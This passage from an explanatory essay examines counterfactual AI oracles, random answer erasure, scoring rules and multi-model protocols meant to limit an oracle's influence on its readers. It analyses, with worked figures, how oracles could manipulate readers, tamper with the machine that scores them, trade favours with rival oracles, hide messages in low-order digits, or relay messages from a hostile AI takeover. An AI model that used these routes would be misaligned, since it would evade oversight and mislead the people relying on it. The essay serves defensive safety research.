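Armstrong and O'Rourke construct other proper rules from any strictly convex function *g*, using *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). This is the height at *F* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the expected score is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. If *g* is also increasing, the operator can ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and *g*(*o*) = *o*^2. Naming an outcome and giving its true probability earns an expected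 score of 0.25, 0.09 or 0.04 respectively, so the oracle names the most likely one.

The argument about influence is the same for one answer as for a thousand. Suppose a harmful message needs 50 answers. The oracle's reward is already fixed at zero for every answer that readers see, and an erased answer adds nothing to the message, so the effect on readers never changes the reward. This argument assumes that each oracle cares only about its own episode, and it can fail when operators repeat questions or consult other oracles.

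If those assumptions hold, the operator can allow long answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on answer length, and they let several questions share one erasure event by adding up the scores. Nearly all the protection then comes from the oracle's lack of motive. If the oracle does have the motive, the 2^*k* bound provides no backup protection.

Erasure has some effect on a bias that has no motive behind it. A forecaster that overrates field A scores worse on erased questions, so training pushes against the bias. This helps only where the outcome reveals the error. If two projects are equally good and the oracle keeps naming the one from field A, the outcome won't reveal the bias.

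### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people did see it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It received the company's number, predicted a profit, and learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them.

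Take company 20, whose baseline profit is 6. A fully trained oracle predicts 6, and if the prediction is erased, it is exactly right. If people read it, the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8,

and the oracle is off by 1.8. A self-fulfilling answer *x* would have to satisfy *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on read answers would aim for that figure.

A learner can drift to the same forecast without aiming for it. Suppose a forecaster always announces the last profit it saw. If it first announces 6 and the profit is 7.8, it announces 7.8 next, then 8.9, 9.5, 9.9 and so on towards 10.5. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6 because it never learns from a profit that its own announcement has affected.

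In the experiment, the error fell to zero on erased questions but not on read ones. Under the 70% and 60% rule, a perfect counterfactual forecast is off by 30% of the baseline whenever people read it. This gives an average squared error of about 19 when questions are spread evenly over the companies. The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works in a small network, but the only reader the oracle could manipulate is a fixed formula, so the result is not evidence about how a capable oracle would behave.

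*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. It predicts what happens if nobody reads it, but the person using it has read it, and knew when asking that they would. The paper favors asking what will happen once people have read the answer, though it acknowledges that this question usually has several self-consistent answers and that choosing among them is itself an act.

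The objection is fair when the operator needs the actual figure. An investor would rather know 7.8 than 6. But for a warning, it is often right to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast that a bridge will fail if nobody is warned is useful because people can then close the bridge.

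Armstrong also suggests in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that an operator could compare an oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure to see how manipulative a prediction could be. For company 20, the prediction is 6 with that assumption and 10.5 without it. A program should make the comparison if possible, because a person would be reading the self-fulfilling answer that erasure was meant to avoid.

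### How often to erase

In the original version of this design, erasures are rare and people read nearly every answer, though descriptions of the design can easily suggest otherwise. The oracle still answers as if nobody would read the result.

The derivation works for any ε above zero, so an operator could also erase most answers. People would then read only a few, and erasure would double as a budget. Here is how the two versions compare over 1,000 questions, each with eight options and a refusal:

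| | ε = 1% | ε = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read, on average | 990 | 100 |
| Training cases gained, on average | 10 | 900 |
| Bits that reach readers | 3,138 | 317 |
| Chance that people read all of five particular answers | 95% | 0.001% |
| Questions needed for 500 training cases | 50,000 | 560 |

Even 317 bits is far above a 20-bit budget. The number of answers read also varies by chance, typically by about 10 in either direction at the 90% rate, so an operator who wants a firm limit still needs to count them. The higher rate is much better at disrupting plans that rely on particular answers, for the same reason that drawing questions at random helps.

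An erasure is also a random audit. If all 10 training cases at the 1% rate turn out well, the true share of bad answers could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 900 cases all turn out well, the share is unlikely to be above 0.3%.

None of this changes the best answer for an oracle that only maximizes its reward. The erasure rate matters more if training has also given the oracle a slight preference for influencing its readers. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on average when erased and a manipulative one scores 0, and let *v* be what the oracle gains, on the same scale, when someone reads the manipulative answer. Manipulation is then the better strategy for the oracle if (1 − ε)*v* is greater than 0.8ε. At an erasure rate of 1%, *v* only has to exceed about 0.008. At 90%, it has to exceed 7.2. A slight distortion requires an even smaller gain, because squared error penalizes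 small errors very little. For company 20, answering 6.1 instead of 6 lowers the score by 0.01 if the answer is erased, or by an average of 0.0001 per question at the 1% rate.

At the higher rate, 900 questions go unanswered and the operator has 900 outcomes to measure. If each outcome requires a field trial, the measuring alone will rule out the higher rate. The operator cannot recover the lost answers by asking again, for reasons that belong in the discussion of repeated questions. In the comments under *Oracle paper*, his post announcing the design, Armstrong says he would rather lower ε than let the operator ask again.

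A reasonable compromise is to start with a high erasure rate and lower it later. While the oracle is new, the operator erases most answers and learns how accurate it is while exposing few people to it. Once several hundred cases have gone well, a lower rate gives people more answers and still supplies some training. The operator should fix the schedule in advance, because an oracle that could lower the rate by performing well would have a reason to think beyond the current question.

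### What can be asked

The automatic system has to measure the outcome in the cases where nobody has read the answer. "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors give the treatment after an erasure and record what happens. If they would try it only on the oracle's recommendation, there is no outcome to score in the erased cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the operator scores the unread ones.

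Some questions require no wait because the outcome already exists. In a hypothetical example from one entry in *Contest*, a laboratory treated 100 mice for cancer five years ago and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle writes a short program to predict survival from a description of the mouse and its treatment, and the scoring system runs the program on the stored records. Readers could not change these outcomes, so erasure mainly protects the operator from the text of the program.

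Armstrong's favorite entries asked the oracle for work that people would otherwise have done themselves. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), he gave the prize for counterfactual questions to Wei Dai. One of Dai's ideas was to have the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. After an erasure, the forum's members write their posts as usual and a program compares them with the prediction. If there is no erasure, researchers read the predicted posts early. The method works only if people still do the work after an erasure, and the answer can be only as good as that work.

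Another entry uses the oracle as an alarm. At the start of a research programme, the oracle picks a time to send a fixed warning. If an erasure event has occurred, no warning arrives, and at the end the researchers enter the time when they wish it had arrived. The oracle's score is the negative of the squared difference between the two times. Researchers can keep the useful early results and stop before the dangerous ones, provided they can still recognise the danger and report it at the end. If the warning can come on any day of a year, or never, its timing uses 8.5 bits of the budget.

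The scoring system is a possible target. Dai's forum idea needs a program that judges how similar two texts are, and he notes that if the program is a machine-learning model, the oracle might write text that attacks it. A simpler measure would be harder to fool but probably worse at recognising a good answer. Subtracting one number from another is among the safest ways to score an answer, which is one reason to prefer numerical questions. The source of the outcome needs protection too, because anyone who can edit the database that records company profits can change the score.

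### Erasure as ordinary training

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, puts the design in more familiar machine learning terms by pointing out that "erasure" just means that the operator has picked an episode for training. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with correct answers, called labels. Here the label is the measured outcome, and the model's output must not influence it. The operator therefore keeps the output hidden until the label exists, and then computes the error. Answers that people read never enter the training data. A commenter on LessWrong gives the same rule as practical advice, saying that nobody should look at a prediction before its outcome is known if it will later serve as training data.

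Because the draw is random and comes after the answer, the training cases are a fair sample of all the cases. Christiano considers this the method's main advantage. Developers usually train a model on one collection of data and use it on another, and the two can differ in ways nobody notices. Random selection prevents systematic differences, and because it continues for as long as the system is in use, the model can also adjust when the world changes. A fair sample can still miss rare events.

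Dai at first thought that an oracle could not cheat on its score because the error calculation was so simple. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the error, and a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with it. Making the machine hard to hack is then the same problem as keeping the oracle in its box.

The exchange changed Dai's mind. Training might produce a model that tries to make its answer match the outcome, or one that tries to make the recorded error small. The two behave identically as long as no tampering occurs, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. Even the first kind of model could make its answer match by breaking out and changing the outcome. Dai concluded that the operator needs a model that acts as though it had no influence on the outcome even when it does, and he called this a rather unnatural kind of agent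 for training to produce.

He also lists problems that erasure was not meant to solve. An oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI system will control its scoring by the time the outcome is known, and answer to suit them. It might also perform very badly while it is still adjusting to a change in the world. He therefore thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke are wrong or misleading when they call their designs safe. That seems right if "safe" covers everything an oracle might do. His criticism doesn't refute their narrower claim that the reward gives no incentive to influence readers, but an operator has to trust that the trained model pursues only that reward.

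### Erasing only in the oracle's model

Holtman proposes a version that never erases an answer in the real world. The oracle builds a model of the real world from its records, then changes one thing to get what Holtman calls the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. It looks for the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and shows that answer to people in the real one.

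The oracle has to predict what would happen if nobody saw an answer, but in all its records people saw one. Holtman notes that the original design solves this with real erasures, which he compares to the exploratory actions a learning system takes to find out what happens. He suggests that a more sophisticated learner could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would tell them as little about the current question as a blank screen. In the company example, a quarter in which the oracle predicted only company 3's profit would show what company 20 earns without a prediction. This works as long as the prediction for company 3 does not affect company 20's profit, which is doubtful if the two are competitors.

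*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a predictive AI system that people can ask about a future event under a similar hypothetical, in which the system's output is deleted at once. The paper warns that if a hypothetical contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. It suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the prediction would do harm.

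Without real erasures, the operator also has no direct way to check the answers. If the oracle predicts 6 and the profit is 7.8, the forecast may have been exactly right for a world where nobody read it, or it may have been wrong. Erasing even 1% of answers would give the operator some cases where they could tell which, so combining the versions probably works better than using Holtman's alone.

### Running short-answer oracles in sequence

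Erasure suits forecasts better than advice, because somebody has to follow advice to find out whether it was good, and by then the answer has influenced the world. *Contest* avoids this problem with a random draw. The question to the oracle is which research team would most consistently beat the others in one-year comparisons between two teams. If the answer is erased, the funder picks two teams at random, supports both for a year and compares them.

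One entry generalizes this into a recipe for converting a low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. The oracle picks an answer from a list *L*. If an erasure event occurs, the operator draws an answer at random from the same list, acts on it and scores the result. The oracle gets the score if the draw matches its own choice, and a fixed amount if it doesn't. The entry sets the fixed amount at minus infinity, which can't be right, because every choice would then have an expected reward of minus infinity whenever *L* has more than one answer, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer a good one. Any finite amount works, because it adds the same constant to the expected reward of every choice.

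The entry's next design runs many such oracles one after another and stops at the first erasure. In its example, the questions are about how to build a faster processor, and each oracle adds a short piece of advice. If an erasure occurs, engineers try to build the processor from the advice so far, and the processor's performance determines the score. If no erasure occurs, the operator gets a long guide made of short answers.

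With 50 oracles and an erasure rate of 1%, the chance that people read all 50 answers is 0.99^50, or 61%. On average they read 39 before the sequence ends. With an erasure rate of 0.1%, the chance that they read all 50 rises to 95%.

Settling each oracle's reward before asking the next no longer causes a delay, because an oracle whose answer is not erased gets its final reward of zero immediately. The entry claims that the finished guide is much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle, but it claims no extra safety for any single answer. The claim about the guide depends entirely on the oracles having no motive to cooperate. Each of the 50 answers is one of eight options or a refusal, so together they carry 158 bits, more than a bit budget would permit.

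The oracles also learn very little from this recipe. An erasure interrupts 39% of the runs, and with eight options the random draw matches the erased answer one time in eight. An oracle therefore gets a score for its own advice in about one run in 20. Collecting 100 such scores would take roughly 2,000 runs and 800 attempts at building a processor. The proposal is practical only for an oracle that already knows a great deal about processors and understands how its reward works without learning it by trial.

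## How erasure breaks down with repeated questions and other oracles

An operator whose answer is erased will usually still want it and may consider asking another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If people read the replacement's answer and act on it, a nearly identical answer will have influenced the outcome used to score the original oracle. The operator wants 𝔼(*F* | E1, E2), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. The original oracle gets the most reward by giving 𝔼(*F* | E1), the expected outcome if nobody reads its own answer, in which case people probably read the replacement's.

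### Asking again

This matters even if no erasure ever occurs. In the example of the 26 companies, company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6*x* if people read a forecast of *x*. Suppose the erasure rate is 1% and the operator is willing to ask one replacement. The replacement has no successor, so it forecasts 6. The original oracle gets a score only after an erasure, when there is a 99% chance that people read the replacement's 6 and the profit becomes 7.8. Its best forecast is

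0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78.

People read that forecast 99% of the time. The operator's willingness to ask again has therefore moved it from 6 to 7.78, and allowing more attempts moves it further:

| Attempts the operator would allow | Original oracle's best forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.86 |
| 5 | 9.90 |
| No limit | 10.50 |

The last figure is the self-fulfilling answer. The oracle doesn't have to foresee the operator's behaviour to reach it, because the profits in its training data already reflect the replacement forecasts.

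Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to do this, perhaps by rewording the question or breaking it into parts. They see it as a special case of a wider problem, that an oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected. An operator who loses the forecast for company 20 can recover much of it by asking about the company's share price. Consistency checks have the same effect. If the operator asks for the chance of a flood and the chance of no flood, and each question has its own draw, people who see only one answer can work out the other.

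Erasure would work least well for a public service. If 100 customers ask about company 20 in the same week, and each answer has a separate 1% chance of being erased, then when one answer is erased, about 98 others still reach customers.

The operator can instead make one draw per topic and, after an erasure, refuse all questions on that topic until the outcome is known. Somebody has to judge what counts as the same topic. Under the similarly strict rules of *Contest*, entrants had to justify using several oracles on one problem. People can still consult a human analyst after an erasure, as long as the analyst has not seen an oracle's answer. The oracle's forecast then describes a world in which people relied on the analyst.

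### When two firms each have an oracle

Erasure can fail even when an operator is careful, if somebody else also has an oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but takes into account that people will probably read the other one.

In the company example, suppose people act on whichever forecasts they can read, and on the average if they can read both. With a 1% erasure rate, an oracle that expects the other to forecast *x* should forecast 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*x*) + 0.01 × 6. The two forecasts agree at about 10.4, close to the self-fulfilling 10.5, although neither oracle is trying to influence anyone. Raising the erasure rate to 50% lowers the forecasts to 7.3, and raising it to 90% lowers them to 6.2.

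Rubi and Johannes argue that when each oracle predicts the response to the others' predictions, together they carry out a search that ends when they reach a self-fulfilling answer or run out of computing power. If there are several self-fulfilling answers, the oracles might settle on any of them. They add that a single oracle can produce the same loop if it tries to predict a world in which it does not exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle.

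Two oracles could conceivably give a much worse pair of answers. Suppose one publishes a long table of share prices and the other a long table of crop yields, and each table encodes the same program, which would bring about exactly those prices and yields if somebody ran it. Each oracle's predictions could then be correct even if its own table were erased, because the other table would be enough to release the program. Nobody has shown that such tables exist or that an oracle would find them, but a design that doesn't limit answer length would allow them.

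Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding these loops requires predictions about a world where oracles cannot exist, and they know of no way to train an oracle to make them. These predictions would also help little with questions such as how to regulate AI. They suggest a compromise in which the oracle imagines a much simpler forecaster in its place. If that forecaster always says 6 for company 20, the profit is 7.8, so the oracle forecasts 7.8 and the reasoning stops there. An operator could make this testable by publishing the simple forecast whenever an erasure occurs. This would not remove the influence of another firm's oracle.

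### A trade between oracles

In the cases so far, the oracles only predict one another. Armstrong describes a game in which they have a reason to cooperate. Each of two counterfactual oracles can give an honest answer or a manipulative one. A manipulative answer contains the design of a system that would reward the *other* oracle. If people read that answer, they build the system.

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so a series of them won't build up a harmful message together, as low-bandwidth oracles answering in turn might. However, two counterfactual oracles can still trade favors. Each can help the other in cases where its own answer is read, in return for help in cases where its own answer is erased and it can earn a reward.

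If each of two oracles' answers has an independent 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it, the chance that a given oracle's answer is erased while people read the other's is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%. The chance that both are erased is 0.01%. So among the cases that affect that oracle's reward, those in which the trade can benefit it outnumber the double erasures by 99 to 1.

Let *g* be what an oracle gains from the trade if people read the other answer, and *l* what it loses if nobody reads either. The trade pays if (1 − ε)*g* is greater than ε*l*, or

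*g*/*l* > ε/(1 − ε).

The gain has to exceed 1/99 of the loss at a 1% erasure rate, the whole loss at 50%, and nine times the loss at 90%.

To see what this means in practice, suppose again that an honest answer earns 0.8 on average and the highest possible reward is 1. A manipulative answer that replaces the honest one might earn 0 in a double erasure. Armstrong points out that the oracles could also hide their messages in the least significant part of their answers, which would cost them very little. Suppose such an answer still earns 0.79. The expected rewards, given that nobody reads the oracle's own answer, are:

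| Erasure rate | Odds that people read the other answer | Both replace the honest answer | Both hide the message | Both honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 1 to 9 | 0.100 | 0.811 | 0.800 |

The trade that requires a large sacrifice stops being worthwhile once the erasure rate exceeds 20%, but the hidden trade remains worthwhile until the rate reaches about 95%. Rounding the answers, which a bit budget already requires, would limit hidden messages more than erasing more often.

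Adding oracles also weakens the protection from a high erasure rate. Suppose any one message can lead people to build a system that rewards every oracle that took part. With 17 oracles and a 90% erasure rate, each oracle can expect an 81% chance that people read at least one of the other 16 oracles' answers, which is enough to make even the trade with the larger sacrifice worthwhile.

At a 1% erasure rate, people read both manipulative answers 98% of the time, even though neither oracle gains anything when they do.

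### One draw for every oracle

The trade works only when people read one oracle's answer but not the other's. That can't happen if a single random draw decides whether people read all the answers or none. An oracle can then earn a reward only when nobody reads any of the answers, and in that case nobody builds the system that would have rewarded it. Honesty earns 0.8, while manipulation earns 0 or 0.79, whatever the other oracle does.

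A shared draw also corrects the two firms' forecasts. Each oracle then predicts a world without either forecast, so both predict 6. An operator who asks five models the same question needs a shared draw for the same reason.

The drawback is that all the answers disappear at once. At a 1% erasure rate, this happens in about one round in a hundred, and people have to be able to manage without any of the answers until scoring is finished. Rival firms would also have to agree on a common draw, perhaps a public lottery held after every oracle has answered. A firm that stayed out would bring back the cases in which the trade can be worthwhile.

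### Making the oracle ignore offers

An operator who cannot control the other oracles might instead change how their own oracle makes decisions. Having it follow causal decision theory, and so consider only what its own answer causes, is not enough. Armstrong holds that two such oracles would not trade with each other. But if a causal oracle can tell from a rival's code that the rival has committed to manipulating, its best reply is to manipulate as well.

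As with low-bandwidth oracles that answer simultaneously, the oracle doesn't have to be certain. If an honest answer always earns 0.8 and the erasure rate is 1%, the oracle only needs to be 81% sure. With a hidden message, it only needs to be 5% sure.

The rival in this example follows functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others can predict or copy. Armstrong's proposal combines the two theories:

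1. The oracle assumes that it will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank, and works out how copies of itself and anyone who can predict it would respond. A rival has nothing to gain by manipulating if it gets a blank in return, so it answers honestly.

2. The oracle treats that response as a fact about the world and chooses its own best answer. Against an honest rival, the best answer is honest.

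Armstrong calls this an "anti-FDT" agent and warns that a rival might pretend it will manipulate no matter what, in which case step 2 would favour manipulating too. The oracle has to recognise such bluffs, including those by a rival whose designer made it inflexible for this purpose. He also warns that the oracle may predict others badly, since they will respond to its actual answer instead of the blank.

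The rule would work poorly for an AI system with wider responsibilities. An agent following it would betray an exact copy of itself even when both would do better by cooperating. The agent would also have a reason to design a successor that did not follow it, so the operator would have to make sure that training or self-modification had not removed the rule.

The oracle also needs to know which oracle it is. If it doesn't, it may choose the policy that works best for all its copies, which makes trade possible again. Armstrong thinks the operator can solve this simply by specifying the oracle's position. One objection is that a distant AI system could simulate the oracle with identical inputs, including the sentence that specifies its position.

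There is also no known way to train a model to follow the rule. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle should ideally ignore both the effects of its predictions and any other connection between those predictions and the world. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an oracle, and they don't know how to make it more likely. A shared draw is therefore better wherever one operator controls all the oracles.

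### Messages relayed from the future

Overlapping questions can also give oracles influence, even when every oracle is honest. In one entry in *Contest*, the operator promises that if an erasure occurs, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message. The entrant noted that operators could chain such predictions to learn about the more distant future, and that this would be a bad idea.

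Suppose an operator asks for a week-ahead message every day:

1. On Monday, the oracle predicts the message that the operator would write the following Monday if nobody read this answer.

2. In that world, there is still a 99% chance that the operator reads Tuesday's answer, which predicts a message from the following Tuesday.

3. The operator copies the useful parts into the message for the following Monday. Monday's oracle predicts this, so its answer now contains news from eight days ahead.

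4. Tuesday's answer can draw on Wednesday's in the same way, so the chain can continue for as long as the daily questions do.

Suppose a hostile AI system would eventually take over in a world where nobody read the oracles' answers. It could write the messages itself and use them to persuade people to build it sooner. Those messages could travel back along the chain to people in the present.

The hostile system would have to make an effort in its own world to gain influence in a different one, where people do read the answers, and it is unclear whether any system would do this. The oracles would also have to be accurate enough for a persuasive message to survive many rounds of prediction. The risk seems much smaller for a forecast of one rounded number than for a page of text.

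A reply in the thread suggested using the erasure to prevent the takeover, and the entrant turned this into a rule. After an erasure for a question about events *N* days ahead, the operator stops using all oracles for *N* days. The answer then describes a world with no later oracle available to relay anything. Because erasures are rare, the operator could buy "erasure insurance" to compensate clients for the interruption.

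The rule leaves the oracles idle more often when questions look further ahead or the erasure rate is higher. With one question a day and a 1% erasure rate, the oracles would be idle on about 6.5% of days if each question looked a week ahead, and on 78% if it looked a year ahead. At a 90% erasure rate, even week-ahead questions would leave them idle on 86% of days. Asking many questions on the same day under a shared draw would reduce the idle time per question.

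The rule works only if other operators stop too, and it doesn't prevent a hostile system that appears within the *N* days from influencing the answer directly. Armstrong proposes a common cutoff date for all questions. If every question asked this year has to be settled by 31 December, no chain of predictions can carry back a message from next year. Settling questions sooner also helps, because a hostile system would have less time to take over before the score was final.

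### Answering with a set

All these repairs are meant to preserve a forecast about a world in which nobody reads the answer. Jobst Heitzig's 2026 paper, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, calls this the wrong world and instead tries to make it safe to ask what will happen once people have read the answer. Heitzig wants to stop the oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling answers, but does not try to remove its influence.

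His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, they lose interest and 10% turns out to be right. An answer of 90% would attract money and effort, and so would also prove correct. So would 80%, but only precariously. The oracle is therefore making a decision about her company when it picks a number.

Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities. It is not enough for the result of announcing the set to fall somewhere inside it. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass that test and have nothing in common, so the oracle would still have to choose. He therefore requires the set to contain exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on any part of it. The oracle can build the smallest such set step by step:

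1. It starts with the probability of success if it declines to answer, which is 40% in the example.

2. For every selection of values from the set so far, it works out what would happen if the founder and her investors acted on that selection, and adds the results.

3. It repeats step 2 until nothing new appears, including any values that the results approach without reaching.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists. In Heitzig's numerical version of the example, this set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the starting point of 40% is below the threshold at which optimism becomes self-reinforcing. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling value gives a range of 10% to 90%, which would be of little use to the founder.

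The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals, higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes, and the reaction to an announced range always falls within the range of reactions to its individual values. The answer is then the interval from the counterfactual forecast, which is the outcome if the oracle gives no answer, to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated announcements would reach. For company 20, this interval is 6 to 10.5.

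This rule stops the oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling answers, but it relies on the oracle's own estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. Only the announcement the oracle does make can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig lists this as an open question. A small error near a threshold could change the answer a lot. Under the interval rule, raising the founder's starting estimate from 79% to 81% would change the answer from "10% to 79%" to "81% to 90%". A hostile oracle could shift the estimate on purpose. An interval with endpoints in whole percentage points also carries 12.3 bits, compared with 6.7 for a single percentage.

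### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Heitzig offers his rule as a component for an approach called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for that approach and proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset to estimate how probable statements are given that data. Outcomes that the predictor's answers influence never feed back into the same training run, so the answers don't need to be erased. Separate software decides which answers to release and, if several would be self-fulfilling, chooses among them by rules people can audit.

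The central requirement is consequence-invariance. Informally, training must not reward or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Formally, training is consequence-invariant if it scores and updates predictors the same way under every relabelling of future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities assigned before seeing the data.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the announced probability, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker to position +5 by favouring "right" below +5 and "left" above it. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant cannot do this, because it must give mirror-image answers to mirror-image questions. If it favours steps towards +5 when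 the marker is to the right of 0, it must equally favour steps towards −5 when the marker is to the left of 0. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

A predictor partway through training will make errors that break this symmetry, so the paper also bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the chance of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount compared with never answering. The bound is

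probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If the randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

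The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on *R* and *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training provides no signal that points towards harm. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice. Their argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce harmful predictions, and that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not report training one.

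To illustrate how small *R* might be, they consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 dangerous misjudgements about each of 100 users. If the misjudgements were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. A single mistaken belief about what harms people could cause most of those errors at once, making *R* far larger.

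The bound does cover long series of questions in one respect, because it defines danger by the effect of the whole series. The argument applies most strongly to coordinated manipulation over many answers. It does not cover a gradual bias caused by unintentional errors.

The guardrail is weaker on this point because it judges one answer at a time. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If it lets each answer raise the log-odds by as much as 0.01, and the increases accumulate, 1,000 answers could raise them by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, and say that anyone deploying the guardrail would have to show how the risks of single answers relate to the risk of the series. For a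 series of limited length, the operator could then divide a total allowance among the answers, much like a bit budget. A total of 0.1 over 1,000 answers would allow 0.0001 for each.

The guarantee also covers only a single predictor, and the paper leaves interactions between several to future work. Two such predictors would have no reward to trade, but each would still have to forecast a world in which people read the other's answers. Their forecasts could therefore drift towards a self-fulfilling figure, like those of the two firms.

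## Combining the defences in one protocol and testing it

An operator can use all five defences at once, but has to combine them carefully because some interfere with others. Suppose a funder wants help choosing one of 1,024 research proposals. Naming a proposal outright would use 10 bits, and several models asked to do so would seldom agree. Even if three models each chose at random from the same 20 favourites, at least two would name the same proposal only 14.5% of the time. The funder can instead divide the proposals into four equal groups, ask the models to pick one, and repeat this with the chosen group until one proposal is left. This takes five rounds, since 4^5 = 1,024, and makes a majority much more likely in each round.

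### One decision in five rounds

Before the first round, staff remove any proposal they would be unwilling to fund. They also fix the number of rounds, the erasure rate and the rule for disagreements. Each round then has five steps:

1. A program deals the remaining projects at random into four equal groups. The groups contain 256 projects each in round 1, then 64, 16, 4 and 1.

2. Three models from different developers each name a group, simultaneously and in fresh sessions. Each model sees the groups in a different order.

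3. One random draw covers all three answers, with a 10% chance of erasure.

4. If there is no erasure, the program gives the models a final reward of zero and shuts them down. It then prints the group that at least two of them named. If no group has two votes, it prints "no majority" and picks a group at random.

5. The projects in that group go into the next round.

The fresh sessions prevent earlier answers from affecting later ones. *AMEL* (2026) gave language models a history of 5 to 50 verdicts, mostly "yes" or mostly "no", and measured how far the next verdict shifted. The shift did not grow with the length of the history, so clearing the history only every few rounds would probably be too late.

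With five possible outcomes in each of five rounds, there are 3,125 possible transcripts, or 11.6 bits. By the 2^*k* bound, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under random answers has at most a 0.3% chance under this protocol. Erasures don't add to the count because the models can't influence the draw. Printing more detail about the votes would add to it quickly:

| What people read after each round | Possible transcripts | Bits | Highest possible chance of the harm, if *p* = 10^-6 |
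|---|---|---|---|
| The winning group, or a random group with no notice of disagreement | 1,024 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| The winning group or "no majority" | 3,125 | 11.6 | 0.3% |
| The same, and whether two or three models agreed | 59,049 | 15.8 | 5.9% |
| All three models' answers | about 10^9 | 30 | no guarantee |
| All three models' answers to three paraphrases | about 10^27 | 90 | no guarantee |

With random answers, every project is equally likely to win, so for a harm that comes from funding the wrong project, *p* is the average risk across the list. Staff have to vet the list first, because if even one of the 1,024 projects were certain to do the harm, *p* would be about one in a thousand and the bound would exceed 100%.

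Giving each model its own random order of groups keeps a shared bias towards the first group listed from skewing the vote. Suppose the models have no preference between the groups themselves, but each names the first one listed 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. If all three were given the same order, the group at the top would win 53% of the rounds that produced a majority. With separate random orders, each group wins 25%. Dealing the projects at random also spreads field A across all four groups in the early rounds, so a model that favours field A has little basis for preferring one group to another until only a few projects are left.

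### What happens in an erased round

People read all five results in 59% of runs. In the other 41%, an erasure ends the series and the funder must do without the oracles' advice.

The question has to match something the funder can measure after an erasure. Finding out which group contains the best project would mean funding every project. The funder can instead draw one project at random from each of the four groups, support all four for a year and have assessors compare them. A program then scores each model by how much the project from the group it chose beat the average of the other three. The funder therefore asks the models which group's randomly drawn project would do best, and the best answer is the group with the highest average quality.

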